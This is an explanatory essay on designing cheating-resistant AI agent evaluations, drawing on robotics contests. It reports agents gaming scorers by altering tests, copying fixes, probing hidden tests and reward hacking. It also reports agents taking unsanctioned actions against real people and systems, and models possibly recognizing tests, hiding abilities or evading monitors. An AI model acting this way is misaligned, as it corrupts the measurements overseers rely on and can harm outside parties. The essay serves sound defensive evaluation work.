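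The language model was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. A program that contains only the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones, but so should many genuine attempts with ordinary bugs. Suppose 100 programs pass the visible tests, of which five contain stored answers and ten are genuine attempts with bugs. Hidden tests would reject all 15, though only five are cheats. That is fine for scoring, because none of the 15 programs works, but counting them all as cheats would triple the measured rate of cheating.

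Hidden tests also don't protect against copied solutions. An agent that finds the official fix for a software bug will pass every test the programmers could think of, and evaluators can detect the copying only by checking the record of where the agent looked.

For now, those records seem fairly complete. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, apparently by the evaluation group METR, collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users, including 18 from capability evaluations. In five of the collected incidents, an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

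That is reassuring about the incidents in the catalogue, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that had erased its tracks would be much less likely to appear there.

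## Designing an AI evaluation with the contests' methods

Evaluators can find a cheat in the logs only after an agent has used it. Contest organizers try to leave fewer openings for cheating, and roboticists have been asking for twenty years how far a contest can also serve as a scientific test. Behnke (2006), in *Robot Competitions*, argued that a laboratory's own video proves little. In a contest, every team does the same task at a set time, away from its own laboratory. But contests score whole machines, so when a robot loses, it is often unclear whether the camera, the software or a motor was at fault. Behnke therefore wanted contests to include separate tests of the parts.

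Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, were more worried about loopholes. In RoboCup's 2005 rescue contest, a team could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator who had already seen the victim on camera could point a heat sensor there and collect more points. Their remedy was to test each robot on many tasks. In HuroCup, a humanoid contest they helped to organize, one robot had to enter eight events, and a special throwing motor that helped in basketball was useless extra weight in the marathon.

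In *Competitions for Benchmarking*, Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015) tried to make a contest more like an experiment. They wanted a set-up that other laboratories could rebuild and repeated trials so that nobody won by luck. Their contest, RoCKIn, scored complete tasks separately from single functions such as recognizing objects. But household robots had up to five runs at each task and RoCKIn counted only the best, so luck still had some effect, as it did in SubT's Tunnel Circuit.

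Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues go further in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), arguing that AI contests should set the standard for testing generative AI. Nearly all worked for Kaggle, which hosts such contests, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But they are frank about how often Kaggle's own contests have leaked answers, and their advice fits the guidance that AI evaluators published in 2025 and 2026.

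Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent can repair faults in unfamiliar software. The evaluator collects 100 programs, puts one fault in each, and writes automatic tests that should pass only when the program works again.

### Step 1: State the ability and name the shortcuts

The evaluator first writes down the purpose, which is to measure whether an agent can find and fix a bug, given the code and a description of what goes wrong. The evaluator then lists ways to pass without doing this. An agent could copy a published fix, alter the tests, write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, or delete the failing feature.

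These shortcuts undermine the test in different ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes task validity (an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested) from outcome validity (the scorer records a success if and only if there was one). An agent that copies a repair undermines only task validity, because the program does work afterwards, while one that alters the tests undermines outcome validity.

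An easy check is to enter an agent that does nothing. Kang (2025) reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that such an agent beat OpenAI's o3-mini on the TAU-bench benchmark. In the repair test, a do-nothing agent should fail on all 100 programs. If it passes on four, the tests for those four do not detect the fault.

The agent also needs rules, and they can easily be too broad. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) told models in a hacking test not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw. But its staff thought it reasonable for a model to download the software's source code, as human researchers do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives a revised rule that permits downloading the source code but bans looking up published analyses and attack code. It recommends stating every rule that evaluators intend to enforce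 and no others. For the repair test, that means banning the four shortcuts and saying that the agent may run the program any number of times.

### Step 2: Limit attempts and feedback

Extra attempts do little harm when nobody could guess the answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test with unlimited submissions, where the answer was a hidden piece of text. But if a faulty program needs one of 20 possible settings, an agent with unlimited submissions can try all 20.

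As in SubT, feedback makes repeated attempts more valuable. Ten yes-or-no replies can identify one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities. An agent may also put exploits in its submissions to learn about the hidden tests, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in its intermediate submissions when METR (2026) tested it. In the repair test, the evaluator accepts one submission per program and confirms only that it has arrived. The agent can still write its own tests and run them freely.

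Some tasks need several submissions, for instance when an agent has to find an unknown number of faults. DARPA faced this in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in August 2025 and had software agents find and repair security flaws without human help. SubT had capped reports, but AIxCC relied on a price. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a description of one team's system, gives the formula:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × points earned

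The multiplier was fairly gentle, although *ATLANTIS* describes the effect of false submissions as significant. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team lost 6 percent of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were right, and 13 percent if 40 percent were. Those figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Suppose a team has one correct submission worth 2 points and is considering a guess worth another 2. A right guess brings its score to 4, and a wrong one reduces it to 1.875. Going by the multiplier alone, the guess raises the team's expected score if it has more than a 6 percent chance of being right. DARPA wanted to leave room for exploration, but an evaluator who wants to discourage guessing would need a steeper penalty.

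### Step 3: Hold tasks back and vary them

Sculley and colleagues treat test material as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model. This standard is strict, because many leading models run only on their developers' servers. The first scored run of the repair test on such a model would count as leaking all 100 programs. A developer can promise not to store the programs, but the evaluator then has to trust the company's policy and everyone who handles the data.

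The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest in software repair, avoided the problem. Entrants submitted their models, and the organizers froze them for three months, then tested them on faults that people had reported in the meantime. An evaluator can use this method only if the developer is willing to hand over the model.

For the repair test, the evaluator publishes 20 practice programs and keeps the 100 scored programs secret. The evaluator also makes a second version of 30 of the scored programs, changing the names and values and moving the fault. If an agent repairs 24 of the 30 originals but only 15 of the new versions, it has probably memorized some of the originals. But the new versions might be harder, so the evaluator should try both sets on a model whose training ended before the originals existed.

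AIxCC's organizers made most of their faults by hand, modelled on old ones, so that models would not have seen the repairs in training. New faults can contain accidental clues, however. In a Kaggle contest about detecting signals from space, the organizers processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgot to reset the file dates, so competitors could work out the answers from the dates. The repair test has the same weakness if the evaluator edits one file in each program and leaves the date of the edit on it.

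### Step 4: Keep the scorer away from the agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI system that searches benchmarks for exploits. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. In some cases the agent and the scorer ran on the same computer, or the scorer relied on results that the agent's own files could change.

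In the repair test, the agent works on a machine that holds neither the hidden tests nor the repaired programs. When it finishes, the evaluator copies only the program's source files to a clean machine and adds the tests there. Because the submitted program also runs on that machine, a separate process that it cannot reach must check its output. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) divides research tasks in a similar way. One agent improves a model, and a separate agent scores it on data that the first agent cannot reach.

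The agent also works offline, which protects people outside the test as well as the score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine hacking test on 28 July 2026. Agents with open internet access had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations.

Working offline makes the test less realistic, because programmers often look things up online. CAISI still runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its hacking tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. The repair test doesn't need those sites if the evaluator installs the necessary packages beforehand.

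### Step 5: Pay people to break the test

Unlike teams at a contest rehearsal, paid testers gain nothing by keeping an exploit secret, and they are likely to find many. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models were told to cheat but were not shown the scorer's code. They found confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

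The evaluator hires two people, has them work separately for two weeks, and pays for every exploit that works, even if the other tester has reported it too. Paying for duplicates makes it possible to estimate how many exploits remain. If one tester finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two testers have found 16 different exploits between them, which leaves an estimated four undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both testers will tend to find the easy ones.

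After repairing these, the evaluator has to search again, since closing one route can leave another open. Wang and colleagues automated this cycle and cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent on four benchmarks. They chose benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and the figure covers only exploits their system could find. Automated attackers are cheap enough to run after every repair, so the paid testers can look for less obvious exploits.

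A repair can also make the scorer reject correct solutions. The evaluator therefore keeps one correct solution for each of the 100 programs and runs the scorer on all of them after every change.

Rehearsals reveal unfair rules as well as exploits. In AIxCC's semifinal, a system could get credit for repairing a flaw only if it had first demonstrated that flaw itself. This hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. For the final, DARPA checked each repair against the demonstrations from all the teams. It also held three unscored rounds with separate tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues.

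### Step 6: Publish a rule for voiding runs

Suppose an agent passes 70 of the 100 programs, and 14 of those passes are exploits. The score is 70 percent if the exploits count as passes, 56 percent if they count as failures, and 65 percent (56 out of 86) if the evaluator discards those runs. An evaluator who chooses among these after seeing the results can make a favoured model look better, so the rule has to come first. It might read:

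A run fails if the agent uses a solution it found, changes the tests, writes code that recognizes them, or removes the faulty feature. The evaluator will void and repeat a run if equipment fails through no fault of the agent. If a developer has given its agent the answers, the evaluator will void all that agent's results. Two reviewers who do not know which model they are judging will decide doubtful cases.

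The rule treats developers separately because a better scorer cannot stop them from giving the agent answers. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also distinguishes "developer-assisted cheating" from exploits an agent finds using only the access it has in a normal test.

A contest for AI agents at CSAW, a cybersecurity event, put the burden of proof on the teams. According to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), the organizers excluded challenges in which a team had broken the rules and gave no score for a correct answer if the record showed an unverified jump to it. The second rule defends well against copied answers, but it could also fail a capable model whose developer hides its reasoning.

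Some cases will be doubtful under any wording. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that wrongly assumed the answers to a programming task were on their machine and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but was not sure it was really cheating, because there were no answers to read. Under the rule above, an agent that tried this and then made an honest repair would pass, though the evaluator should record the attempt.

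### Step 7: Read the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what an agent did in a run. If a share q of passing runs are exploits, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts contain none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 percent of passing runs are exploits, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. An evaluator who reads 60 passing runs and finds no exploits can therefore be fairly confident that exploits make up less than 5 percent of passes, but cannot rule out a rate of 1 percent.

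| Share of passes that are exploits | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the evaluator runs each program ten times, there may be 700 passes, too many to review without software. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving three AI reviewers each transcript, along with the intended solution and examples of cheating, and combining their scores. Dubois and colleagues advise checking some of the runs that such software did not flag, to learn how much it misses. They also suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps.

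Asking a model about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for reviewing its transcripts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

Now suppose the evaluator has run each program once. The agent passed 70, and people read a random 35 of those passes and find that 7 are exploits. That is 20 percent, so

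corrected score = 70 × (1 − 7/35) = 56

The corrected estimate is 56 percent. Because the readers saw only half the passes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 48 to 62 percent. The estimate also assumes that the readers noticed every exploit in the passes they read. If they noticed only 80 percent, exploits made up 25 percent of passes, and the corrected score should be 52.5 percent.

The failed runs need reading too. If people check 15 of the 30 and find one good repair that the scorer wrongly rejected, there are probably about two among all 30, which would raise the 56 to 58. An agent may also have failed because of a missing tool or a poor harness. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

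The evaluator should publish both 70 and 56. The 56 is the better estimate of honest repairs, but it depends on the readers' judgment, which other people can check only if they know the starting figure. Only the 70 can be compared with older, unaudited results. A customer would also want to know whether a model scored 56 without any exploits or scored 70 before its exploits were discounted.

### Step 8: Version every repair and rescore old results

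Suppose the evaluator finds a flaw in the scorer after publishing results for two models. Under version 1.0, model A passed 70 programs and model B passed 66. Under the corrected version 1.1, A passes 61 and B passes 64, so B moves ahead of A. Kang reports a similar effect in SWE-bench Verified, where fixing errors changed 24 percent of the rankings.

Evaluators need to keep every submission so that, when only the scorer changes, they can rescore the old files without running the models again. If the task or its instructions change, the models have to run again, and a model that is no longer available keeps its old score, marked with the old version number. Stored transcripts also help. CAISI notes that SWE-bench's public collection let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole after people had discovered it.

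An evaluator can close a loophole by changing the task instead of banning a tool. In 2004, about half the teams in HuroCup's obstacle race used infrared distance sensors. The committee thought these were too specialized but kept them legal, and added holes and gates that the sensors could not easily detect. According to Anderson and colleagues, fewer teams used the sensors after that, and few complained when the committee banned them in 2009. Similarly, if agents in the repair test find faults by searching for a telltale comment, the evaluator can put the same comment in every file.

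### Where the comparison with contests weakens

A robotics team understands the rules, fears disqualification, and gets only a few runs. An AI model may knowingly break the rules, because a voided run has no consequences for it unless its developer uses the result in training. AISI observed models that considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. Voiding a run therefore corrects the score but only weakly deters the model. It should deter developers more, since they have customers and a reputation to lose.

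Kouremetis's experiments showed that written instructions reduce cheating, and an evaluator can use bait to test how well they work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts the solution and the tests in a monitored folder and records whether the agent opens them. Some versions of the instructions only ask the agent not to hack, while others give clues about the forbidden exploit. The monitor misses any exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so the evaluator still has to read transcripts.

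Limits on attempts are less effective when runs are cheap. AIxCC gave each finalist $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to language models, so even software agents can be expensive to test. But the repair test is small, and a developer could build an imitation and practise on it thousands of times. A short rehearsal can also miss rare exploits. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in 24 runs and a 99 percent chance in 5,000. But the evaluator can also use cheap runs to look for rare exploits before anyone else does.

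If a developer trains a model on the test's scores, the flaws that the paid testers missed do much more harm, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. Reading transcripts can also lose its value, because a developer that penalizes only the cheating its monitor catches may end up with a model that cheats in ways the monitor misses. This is why METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. The evaluator should therefore keep the scores and the reviewers' instructions out of training.

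Secrecy is harder to restore in an AI evaluation than in a contest. DARPA could move the objects in a tunnel after a team had seen them, but leaked test material may end up in the training data of every later model. A leak also weakens rescoring, because the results of a model tested before it are no longer comparable with those of a model trained after it. Publishing transcripts so that outsiders can check the work exposes test material too. If the evaluator publishes the transcripts for 20 programs each year, the original 100 will last five years.

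Robotics contestants can know they are being tested without spoiling the results, because the organizers want to see their best performance. A model that recognizes a test might follow the rules more carefully than it would at work, so transcripts without violations would be weaker evidence about its normal behavior. It might also hide an ability, which would make its score too low. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Small clues may be enough for a model to recognize a test. Dubois and colleagues mention one whose error messages included a folder named "benchmark". Paid testers can look for such clues, but removing them all is difficult when the tasks themselves look artificial.

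Isolating the scorer is the most reliable method. An agent without a network connection cannot download a solution, whether or not it understands the rules or knows it is being tested.

### How to count an exploit

Evaluators disagree about how an exploit should affect a score, and the choice can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same runs produced three very different time horizons, depending on how exploits were scored.

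| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts exploits as failures. CAISI's *Background* gives a good reason for this. A test is valid only if it measures what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model meant to cheat. CAISI adds that loopholes disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions. In the repair test, an agent that copied a solution has not shown that it can repair anything.

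A model that passes a task through an exploit may still be able to do it honestly, so counting exploits as failures can understate the model's ability. The evaluator can reduce this error by closing the loophole and running those tasks again. If the agent used exploits to pass on 14 programs and honestly repairs 7 of them on the second try, its score rises from 56 to 63.

Some exploits are evidence of ability, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In another case, a mistake in the set-up made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems. A copied answer is much weaker evidence, because it shows little more than that the model can search.

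The third option is to report exploits as a separate finding about the model's behavior, which can include failed attempts. This is useful to anyone who plans to give the model unsupervised work. The drawback is that many readers want a single number.

For most tests, it is best to count exploits as failures in the main score, print the uncorrected score next to it, and publish the exploit rate separately. An exploit that uses the ability named in step 1 should also be described separately, because adding it to the score would mix it with tasks that the model solved as intended. The results may still be inconclusive. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.
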